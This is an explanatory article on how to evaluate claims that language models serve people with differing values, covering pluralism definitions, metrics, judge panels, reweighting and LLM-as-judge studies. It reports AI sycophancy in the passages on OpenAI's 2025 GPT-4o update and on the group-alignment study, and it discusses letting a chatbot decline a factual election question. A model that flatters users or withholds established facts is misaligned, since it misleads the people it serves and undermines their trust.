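# Whose judges count when evaluating claims of pluralistic alignment

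## What a claim of pluralistic alignment says and how it is tested

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, serve people who disagree about values, politics or taste. A pluralistic alignment claim is a statement that a model serves, represents or can adapt to such people. For example, a laboratory might claim that its new model "wins" with a diverse public because people who saw its answers beside a rival's chose the new model 60% of the time. That figure describes only the people who voted, so readers can't tell whether the model serves both the old and the young without knowing who voted and how many voters came from each group.

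Real announcements sometimes include little information about the judges. In *Grok 4.1* (2025), its announcement of a new chatbot model, xAI reported that voters preferred the model to its predecessor in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic, but it did not describe the voters. Anthropic was more specific in February 2026, when it reported that users in early testing of Claude Code, its programming tool, preferred its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the previous version roughly 70% of the time. That is decent evidence about the preferences of people who use a programming tool. Neither company presented its figure as proof of pluralism, and a laboratory that wanted to do so would need much more evidence.

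### Votes that train models and votes that rank them

A judge here is anyone who rates or compares a model's outputs, and the panel is the set of judges that an evaluation uses. Judges take part in both training and evaluation. During training, they compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this procedure and is named after it.

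Evaluators compare finished models with one another. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then presses a button to say that the left answer is better, the right one is better, they tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Some evaluators replace the visitor with a language-model judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs.

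A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two outputs is better, or that they tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this format because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Later evidence supports their choice. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across the unchanged pairs, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which answer was better. Comparisons are therefore steadier than absolute grades, but they don't show whether people find either answer good, so a model can win most of its comparisons among people who think both answers are poor.

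### Three claims under one word

The field's vocabulary comes largely from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), who distinguished three meanings of "pluralistic" as applied to a model in *Position*. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In the example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

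Under Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. On the streets question, a single reply would set out all three positions.

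Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective. For example, if a user asks a steerable model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it reasons coherently from that priority instead of reverting to its default position.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as people in a population hold that opinion. A thousand separate requests to choose one of the three options should produce about 500 answers for broad expansion, 300 for exemptions and 200 for the status quo.

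A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it lays out all three positions every time, its replies won't match the split of views in any opinion poll. If it instead gives one position per reply, in exactly the right proportions across replies, each resident who asks once hears only one view.

None of the three means that people liked the answers better. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after developers tuned them, using survey questions with known human answers. For Google's small model Gemma 7B, the distance between its answers and those of US respondents grew from 0.36 to 0.52 after tuning, on a measure where zero means the two distributions are identical. The distance also grew for nearly all the other models they tried. Those models are now old and the experiment was modest, but it is enough to show that we can't conclude a model represents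 people just because they prefer it.

### What would count as evidence

Wu and Bodhwani ask for two numbers for an Overton claim. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that the model presents. Validity is the share of the views the model presents that people hold. Suppose residents hold three views, and the model presents two of them, broad expansion and exemptions, along with a plan for rooftop roads that no resident supports. Its coverage and validity are both 2/3. Without validity, a model could raise its score by inventing positions.

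In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 1,208 people who mirrored the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 contested questions, wrote down a personal view, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used those votes to sort participants into opinion groups. A viewpoint counted as covered when its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. The models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.0. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.687. The score measures only coverage, so adding views that nobody holds would not directly lower it.

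The same work brings out an easily missed choice about how to weight viewpoints when scoring coverage. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that presented only two of them, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%, would score 0.33 if every viewpoint were weighted equally and about 0.66 if each were weighted by its share of the population. Equal weighting lowers a model's score more for leaving out small minorities than weighting by prevalence does. Both scores can reasonably be called "coverage".

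Steering needs a different test, because a model that changes its answer on request may have changed it in the wrong direction. Suppose the instruction is to answer as residents with limited mobility would, and a survey of those residents finds 20% for broad expansion, 60% for exemptions and 20% for the status quo. The gap between the model's answers and the survey can be measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A model that by default reproduces the city's 50/30/20 split is at a distance of 0.3 from this group. Steering helps if it moves the model to 10/80/10, which reduces the distance to 0.2. If it moves the model to 0/100/0, the distance rises to 0.4, because the model has responded strongly to the label but caricatured the group by assigning the majority view to everyone in it. When the instruction names a value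 instead of a group, there may be no survey to compare with, and the evaluator needs judges who can say whether the answer follows from that value.

Distributional claims also rely on surveys. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used collections of survey questions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. A single distance figure is not enough here either. A model that answers 30/50/20 and a model that answers 50/50/0 are both at a distance of 0.2 from the city's 50/30/20, but the second leaves out the view held by one resident in five.

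### Juries and welfare functions

None of these tests uses votes on which model is better. Such votes can still bear on pluralism if the evaluator keeps them apart by person, and Sorensen and colleagues gave this arrangement a name, the jury-pluralistic benchmark. It has two parts. Every juror $j_i$ assigns a number, a utility, to each response, and the evaluator measures each juror separately. A welfare function $w$, stated openly, then turns the $n$ utilities into one score. They suggest a family of functions with a single dial, $\alpha$. The evaluator raises every utility to the power $1-\alpha$, takes the mean $M$ of the results, and then undoes the power:

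$$M = \frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}, \qquad w_\alpha = M^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean (the $n$-th root of the product, also known as Nash welfare), and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the utility of the worst-off juror.

Suppose three jurors score one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher mean, 6.7 to 6. The second has the higher geometric mean, 6 to about 5.45, and the higher score from its worst-off juror, 6 to 2. The definition requires the evaluator to state the rule for combining scores because the same scores can favour different answers under different rules.

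The jury image comes from *Jury Learning* (2022), a system that predicts each annotator's verdict and then combines the predictions for a chosen jury. Over 550 juries of ten, its average error was 0.27, against 0.41 for a conventional model that predicted the aggregate label directly. Modeling annotators separately thus improved the prediction of their average too. It is less clear how much the welfare function matters in practice. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), researchers at DeepMind selected candidate consensus statements under three welfare functions and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. They suspected that their utilitarian version was already helping the least satisfied participants. When all the candidates are attempts at consensus, there may be few cases like the 9, 9, 2 above, where the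 functions would favor different statements.

A harder problem is that adding up utilities assumes one person's 6 means the same as another's, but people use rating scales differently. The geometric mean reduces this problem because its ranking stays the same if one juror multiplies every score by a constant, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. It also extends the jury beyond users to everyone the system's decisions affect. For car-free streets, that includes delivery drivers who have never used a chatbot.

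### Whose judgments settle the claim

The delivery driver raises the question of the reference population, meaning the people whose judgments are meant to decide whether the claim is true. The 50/30/20 split belonged to the residents of the whole city, but its shopkeepers might divide 10/30/60. A model that answers 50/30/20 would then match the residents exactly while being badly wrong about the shopkeepers, so the sentence "the model reflects public opinion on car-free streets" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies which public. Range claims have the same gap, since a position with no support in one country may be common in another. So do jury claims, because the choice of jurors can decide the result.

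The reference population may be obvious for a model with a narrow use, but it is not for a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues left open who the target should be for a product like ChatGPT. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish claims about a population as a whole, about countries or regions, and about subgroups, and they insist that success with a larger group does not establish success with the smaller groups within it. Of the 70 works they reviewed on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, only 29 specified both a pluralistic objective and a reference group with human data behind it. Some of the other 41 had different aims, so the count does not measure carelessness, but it does show how often the word "pluralistic" is used without specifying a population.

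The panel and the reference population are rarely the same people. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom and weighted the results to census figures, so their ranking applies to those two countries. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, by contrast, decided for themselves to take part, and 77% of their conversations up to January 2024 were in English.

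### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of them that a model wins, but it depends on how the evaluator counts ties. If a model wins 50 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 50% when ties count as nothing, 60% when a tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% when the evaluator discards ties. Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win. In their data, judges declared a tie only 10% of the time on the overall winner but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, so the treatment of ties can account for much of the win rate on the subjects where pluralism matters most.

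A win rate also depends on the opponents. To compare many models that have not all met equally often, evaluators commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one score and derives its chance of winning from the difference between two scores. In its older form each system has a positive strength $p$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad r = \ln p.$$

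Suppose models A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%. In practice, the evaluator starts with the votes and looks for the strengths that make those votes most probable. A and C don't need to be compared directly, because their results against B are enough to estimate their relative strengths.

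Arena publishes its scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Small gaps can look larger than they are. xAI called Grok 4.1's 31-point lead over the best model from another company "a commanding margin", but a lead of that size means winning about 54 comparisons in 100. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), listed the top two models at 1527 and 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, a gap that means the top model wins 51 comparisons in 100.

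The formula gives each model one quality score and treats its chance of winning as the same whoever is judging, as if every vote came from what *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) calls a generic or "average" person. Suppose that in one public everybody picks A over B 60% of the time, while in another 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. Both publics produce a score gap of 0.405, so nobody can tell them apart from the scores. The second kind of disagreement occurs in practice. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra and Lanka, 2026) found that nearly two-thirds of decisive votes cancelled out, and traced this to structured differences by language, task and time.

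Chiang and colleagues knew that the assumption might fail. They responded that, with a suitable statistical correction, the error bars around the scores remain valid even when the model is wrong. That is correct, but the error bars then describe the best single score for the pooled votes. A large sample makes that score precise, but the score still need not match any voter's opinion.

### The decisions an evaluator faces

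The laboratory with the 60% figure therefore still has most of its work to do. It must say which of the three claims it is making and name the reference population. It then needs a panel whose verdicts can represent that population's, and it must decide whether language models may replace any of the human judges. Next it must choose the prompts and candidate answers, whether judges compare or rate the answers, and how ties count. It must then combine the verdicts by pooling every vote, giving each group equal weight or applying some other welfare function. With more than two models, it also needs a rule, such as Bradley–Terry, for turning the combined verdicts into a ranking.

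The last step is the report, which Wu and Bodhwani say should give the objective, the reference population and how the evaluator sampled it, how the judgments and model answers were produced, and the metric. For any statement about a subgroup, they also want the number of people in it and the uncertainty. Much of this depends on choices made at the start. An evaluator who never asked the judges their age cannot report results by age, and weighting cannot supply the votes of a group that nobody recruited.

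## Choosing the people who judge

At least six kinds of people have some claim to a place on the panel: the model's current users, the developer's paid annotators, a sample of citizens that matches the census, people affected by the system, members of the group the model is said to serve, and experts in the subject. Their views can differ a great deal. At a Berkeley workshop in August 2026, Emma Pierson showed poll results in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative (Dai, 2026, *Who is the public?*). The polls covered attitudes to AI in general, not preferences between pairs of answers, but they are a reason to be wary of treating users as representative of the public.

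### What gives a verdict its weight

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three reasons for listening to a judge, called extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, judges apply the designers' own standards to more cases than the designers have time for. Under evidence, judges report on something that doesn't depend on the designers, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Under authority, a verdict counts because of who gave it, as a jury's does. The paper is about the judgments used to train models, but the same distinction applies to evaluation. Designers lose nothing by overruling a judge who only extends their views. If they overrule a reliable judge whose verdict is evidence, they ignore that evidence, and if they overrule a judge with authority, they override a decision that was the judge's to make.

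How to treat disagreement also depends on why the judges were consulted. Disagreement is error when judges are meant to extend the designers' views, but it is part of the finding when they represent a community, and an evaluator who drops the dissenters makes the measurement inaccurate. The wording of the question can move the same person from one role to another. A judge extends the designers' views when answering "Which answer best fits company policy?", provides evidence of what people think when answering "Would most people find this offensive?", and makes a decision when answering "Should the system be able to produce this?"

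When instructions are vague, judges have to pick their own role, and Coyne thinks this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Such disagreement can make a win rate seriously unreliable. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing by AI, warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote depends on which annotators happened to take part.

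### Users and paid annotators

Current users bring their own tasks, know what they wanted, and are affected by the answer. For a programming tool, they come close to being the reference population. But what they approve of on first reading may not be good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

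OpenAI used user votes both to train that update and to test it. In training, it added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear) in check. Before the release, it also tried the update on a small set of real users and tracked their clicks and the time they spent. The company's expert testers sensed a problem that its other checks missed, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects.

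Someone who defends relying on users' judgments could reply that OpenAI asked users too soon. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* takes that view, blaming a focus on short-term feedback and promising to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Asking again after a month might well reveal regret. But it would still miss everyone who tried the model and left, or who never had a reason to try it, and a claim about the public needs their judgments too.

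Paid annotators are easier to study. The evaluator can train them, check their attention, ask their age and give them all the same prompts. But people who work for a developer may end up judging as the developer would, especially if it hires them for that. The researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". Coyne notes that agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an annotator. A panel filtered this way can't show that anyone outside the company agrees with the company. The panel was also small, and of the 19 annotators who gave their details, 74% were under 35 and none was 65 or older, according to figures compiled in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024).

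Coyne answers that developers may decide some matters themselves. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and the company that makes it has a fair claim to choose. Researchers can also pay judges without screening them for agreement. When Anthropic's researchers collected votes on helpfulness and harmlessness for a 2022 paper, they removed only a few workers, for very poor work. But pay affects who takes part. Dai puts the usual rate in academic studies at up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

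### Citizens and the people a system affects

A demographically representative sample of citizens has the best claim to authority. No single annotator has the right to decide for everyone else, but Coyne argues that a random or representative group might, as a "mini-legislature", and points to philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. One objection is that nobody elected the panel, and the developer still picks the questions and the rule for counting votes. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison holds only if the developer commits in advance to follow the panel's decisions. A developer that polls 1,000 citizens and then ignores any result it dislikes has used them only as advisers. If it still advertises a public mandate, it is doing what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", because it appears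 to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

Small minorities have another reason to distrust such a panel. A group that makes up 5% of the population gets 5% of the seats and can lose every vote. Majority rule is easier to accept when today's losers may win on another issue, which a permanent minority is unlikely to do. Coyne therefore distinguishes a representative panel, which mirrors the population's proportions, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people, even those from small groups. An evaluator can have both by recruiting extra members of small groups and deciding openly how much weight to give their votes.

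Affected people include many who never use the system, like the delivery drivers on the car-free streets. They bear the consequences and may know of harms that nobody else would think of. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) defines democratic approaches to alignment as those in which affected stakeholders decide, in contrast to approaches that defer to experts on norms. In practice, nobody can draw a sample of everyone affected, because no list of them exists. For a general assistant, they include its users, the people who read what it writes, and workers whose jobs it changes.

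The solution is to narrow the claim. For a model that advises one city on closing streets, an evaluator can list residents, shopkeepers, drivers and people with limited mobility, and recruit judges from each group. Larger groups could still use the model to impose their will on smaller ones. Steingrüber and Baum regard illegitimate coercion as a serious problem for democratic approaches and lean toward hybrids that combine public participation with expert judgment and institutional safeguards.

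### Experts and questions of fact

The right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on a vote. A majority vote can help to find it, but only if the judges are more likely to be right than wrong, a condition of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because most people hold a misconception on the subject, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A representative panel doesn't help, because its members hold the misconception in the same proportion as the public. Coyne therefore gives questions of fact to people with relevant knowledge and allows the evaluator to exclude the rest.

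The objection to using experts as judges is that they rarely limit themselves to factual questions. A doctor knows how often a drug causes nausea, but that doesn't settle how much nausea a patient should accept for a given benefit. Experts may also overlook what people learn from experience. The remedy is to give different questions to different groups. Doctors can check the medical claims in an answer, patients can say whether it is clear and respectful, and a citizens' panel can say whether an assistant should recommend a treatment or only describe the options.

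Some cases are hard to split cleanly between matters of fact and matters for public judgment. Coyne gives the example of a chatbot asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne would let the public decide whether the chatbot gives it or declines to comment. A critic might doubt that this is right as a general rule, since a panel that voted for silence would keep an established fact from users who asked for it. At the least, an evaluator should record the vote on whether to answer separately from the check on whether the answer is true.

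### How panels get their members

If "the public" is to judge, the organizer still has to choose how to recruit people. A self-selected sample consists of people who choose to take part, like the visitors to Chatbot Arena. For a quota sample, the organizer sets a number for each category, such as 50 women and 50 men, and accepts willing people until each category is full. For a probability sample, the organizer selects people at random, and every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The Pew Research Center recruits its American Trends Panel largely this way, by inviting people at randomly drawn home addresses.

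The known chances of being selected matter because the usual margins of error are calculated from them. With a quota sample, the evaluator has to assume, for example, that the women who signed up judge like the women who didn't. Probability samples require a weaker version of the same assumption, because people can refuse the invitation.

A panel can also meet its quotas without representing the population. If half of a city's adults are women and half are over 45, a panel of 50 men under 45 and 50 women over 45 meets both quotas exactly but contains no women under 45 and no men over 45.

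### What reweighting can repair

An evaluator with an unbalanced panel can give more weight to the groups it has too few of. Each person in group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the population}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the panel}}.$$

Suppose 100 people from that city compare models A and B:

| | Share of city | People on panel | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
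| Under 45 | 50% | 80 | 0.625 | 70% |
| 45 and over | 50% | 20 | 2.5 | 30% |

Counted as they stand, the votes give A a win rate of 62%. After weighting, A has exactly 50%, so a clear win has become a tie. The correction has a price, because half of the result now rests on 20 people. By a standard approximation, the panel is as informative as an unweighted one of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{156.25} = 64 \text{ people.}$$

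Weighting also assumes that the 20 older panelists judge like other older residents, which may be wrong if they all joined through a website. If only 10% of the city's older residents would choose A, the true figure for the city is 40%, and the weighted panel is off by ten points even though its ages match the census exactly. If the panel had included nobody over 45, the formula would have divided by zero.

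Kirk and colleagues ran into these limits with PRISM, their collection of ratings. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and used its option for samples that match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but not on combinations of these traits. The researchers tried to correct this afterward by choosing a subset of participants in census proportions, but they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The UK sample shrank from 283 eligible people to 243 and the US sample from 297 to 230, and some groups were still off by as much as seven percentage points. The UK subset still had too few people over 65, and the US subset had too many white people. The researchers also had to leave out participants who reported a non-binary gender, because the census figures had no such category.

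### How the choice of raters changed the winner

PRISM contains ratings by 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first completed a survey about their background and values. They then wrote opening prompts, usually six: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four models replied to each opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

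The models' rankings changed with the raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, while Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. These regional shifts are weak evidence, because Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models, and PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia. Of the 118 from Africa, 91 were natives of South Africa, because Prolific had no eligible workers living elsewhere on the continent.

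Their experiment on who picks the model is more informative. The researchers drew a panel from their US participants and selected the model its members rated highest on average. They then used a wider population's ratings to measure how well that model suited the whole sample, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. They repeated the draw many times for each kind of panel. Some panels were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white, or all 45 or older.

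Larger representative panels did better than smaller ones. Panels of men picked models that suited the whole US sample less well than those picked by representative panels of the same size, and people outside the group that chose tended to be worse off. White panels picked models that the whole sample liked better than those picked by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off. This is probably because most of the sample was white, so white panels found the majority's favorite more reliably, and the majority's gain outweighed the minority's loss in the overall average. An evaluator who looked only at that average would conclude that excluding non-white raters had improved the panel.

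No model came close to suiting everyone. The best one for the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared beside three others. Results for the UK were similar.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Panels chose among finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on each panel's votes. Groups also talked about different things, so the researchers could not separate differences in taste from differences in topic. The panelists also came from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction the researchers measured. A representative panel therefore included some of the non-white participants whose welfare was at stake, which gave it an advantage that a panel of strangers would not have.

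Later work has filled some gaps. HUMAINE, the census-weighted study by Petrova and colleagues, covered more demographic groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated taste from topic by having many people judge the same prompts. They also found a problem that better recruitment cannot solve.

### Diverse judges, similar options

Suppose a perfectly representative panel compares two models' answers about car-free streets, and both answers favor a broad expansion. Residents who want to keep access for cars can vote only on which answer is shorter or more polite. Their votes may look just like their neighbors', and the evaluator may conclude that the city supports the expansion.

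Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, checked whether real models are alike in this way. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of a Llama model. The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on personal autonomy ("self-expression").

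In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales around a balanced middle. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the replies on the same scales. In English, nearly all the replies fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Even a range extending down to the lowest score of any model on each scale covered only 41% of people's scores. Drawing several replies from one model didn't help much, as a set of four ordinary replies included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

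To test whether this mattered for learning preferences, they reused PRISM's prompts but replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose whichever answer better expressed a given value, such as tradition. They then trained models on its choices. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved the models toward the value. When a single model had written the answers to be diverse, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The design is clever because the result doesn't depend on who is on the panel. Even a rater who always preferred traditional answers could not have conveyed that preference by choosing among PRISM's answers. GPT-4o also scored the results, and it had agreed with hand-made labels only 78 to 86% of the time, but its errors can hardly explain so large a difference between the datasets.

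The researchers used diverse answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Of the annotators, 2,215 form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative because they did not match them on education or region.

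The remedy doesn't transfer directly to a test of two finished models, because the evaluator has to show the models' actual answers, even if they are nearly the same. But the evaluator can add reference answers that take other positions, as in the YouGov survey, or ask whether either answer is acceptable. If the residents who want to keep car access consistently prefer a reference answer to both models' answers, the evaluator learns something that comparing only the two models could not show. Reference answers written by a model need the same validity check as an Overton reply.

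### Should a group be the only judge of its own model?

When a developer adapts a model to a particular group, members of that group seem the obvious judges because they know whether an answer expresses their position or a caricature of it. Outsiders might prefer the caricature. But a model trained on a group's opinions may also learn to please the group in other ways, and judges who enjoy being agreed with may not mark this as a fault.

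In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects. They used three methods to adapt four small open models to 13 groups of Americans defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status, which produced 156 adapted models. One method just named the group in the prompt. The other two trained the model on arguments for the group's most common answers in Pew surveys. The researchers measured fit by how often a model favored the group's most common answer on survey questions held out from training.

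They then ran seven tests of sycophancy on material that did not hint at any group. Some tests measured whether a model changed a correct answer when the user doubted it. Others used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The community had blamed the poster in every case, and the researchers measured how warmly the model sided with the poster.

Direct preference optimization, the best training method, teaches a model to favor the group's answer over a rejected one. It improved the fit for every group, but unevenly. Models fitted Democrats better than Republicans at the start, and the gap roughly doubled. They initially fitted women less well than men, but the fit for women improved about three times as much and ended up better. The models' behavior also changed in other ways. Models adapted to Republicans affirmed the Reddit authors less than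 before in all four cases, while models adapted to Democrats affirmed them more in three out of four. When challenged, models adapted to Democrats also gave up fewer correct answers than before, but those adapted to Republicans did not.

The changes ran in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out when averaged. Of the 52 models trained with the best method, nine showed almost no change in their average across the seven tests, even though each had changed by more than a standard deviation on at least one.

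This is good evidence that a test of fit is not enough. It is weaker evidence against using members as judges, because Zhao and colleagues compared models with survey answers and never asked members to rate an output. Members might have noticed the changes and objected. Not every change is flattery, either. A model that takes an author's side may have absorbed the group's views about family duty, as the researchers point out. They also trained each model only once, and none had more than eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have.

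It makes sense to let a group's members judge whether a model expresses their views, but to check facts against an answer key, since the right dose of a medicine is the same for Democrats and Republicans. Outsiders should also have a say when the output reaches them, for example when a model adapted to shopkeepers writes to delivery drivers. This could give a majority a veto over how a minority's model speaks, but the veto is much narrower if outsiders judge only what the model does to them, such as threatening them or spreading falsehoods about them, and not whether they like the group's opinions.

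The evaluator must also decide who counts as a member of a group. Zhao and colleagues counted independents with the party they leaned toward and dropped people who leaned toward neither. Within each group, they trained the model to reject every answer except the most common one. If 40% of a group chose one answer and 35% another, the model learned to reject the answer of more than a third of the people it was supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a population, but not to assume that a group has one viewpoint. A panel of group members can catch the error of treating the most common answer as the whole group's view only if the evaluator also recruits from the 35%.

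## Using language models as judges

Recruiting enough people from every group is slow and expensive, so many evaluators hand some or all of the judging to a language model. They can use a single judge to represent everyone, without telling it whose taste to apply. Or they can tell the judge to answer as a member of each group of interest in turn, which researchers call persona prompting.

### How the two kinds of judge work

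The evaluator shows a single judge a prompt, two answers and a description of what makes an answer good, and the judge picks a winner or declares a tie. Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators ask twice, reversing the order the second time. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), a method in which models judge one another, records a tie if a judge picks a different winner each time. The evaluator then counts the verdicts like human votes.

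A persona-prompted judge gets an extra line describing a person, such as a Black woman or a man with a college degree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked such judges to rate short texts on a five-point scale. They read off the probability that the model gave to each of the five options and compared this spread with the ratings of real people who fit the description. If $P_k$ is the share of the model's probability on the first $k$ options, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's ratings there, the similarity is

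$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|,$$

which is 1 for identical spreads and 0 when each side puts everything on an opposite end of the scale.

One Reddit comment in their data shows why they didn't just compare averages. Four men rated how offensive it was, and all chose the second or third option. Of four women, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle option and one chose "very offensive". The average rating was the same for both groups. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.91 when it answered as a man. When it answered as a woman, it scored 0.67 because it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the ratings chosen by the two women who were offended.

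### A single judge on questions that divide people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how a single judge behaves when people disagree. They used two sets of human comparisons, MultiPref (10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. A pair had an agreed winner if no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

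The researchers also read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common reason, and about a fifth of the disagreements involved ambiguous prompts. Most of the disagreement reflected differences in taste or interpretation, and careless annotation explained little of it.

They then gave pairs of each kind to an automated judge and counted how often it named a winner:

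| What people thought | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when people considered two answers equally good, so it could detect such ties to some extent. But it picked a winner about as often when people were sharply divided as when they agreed.

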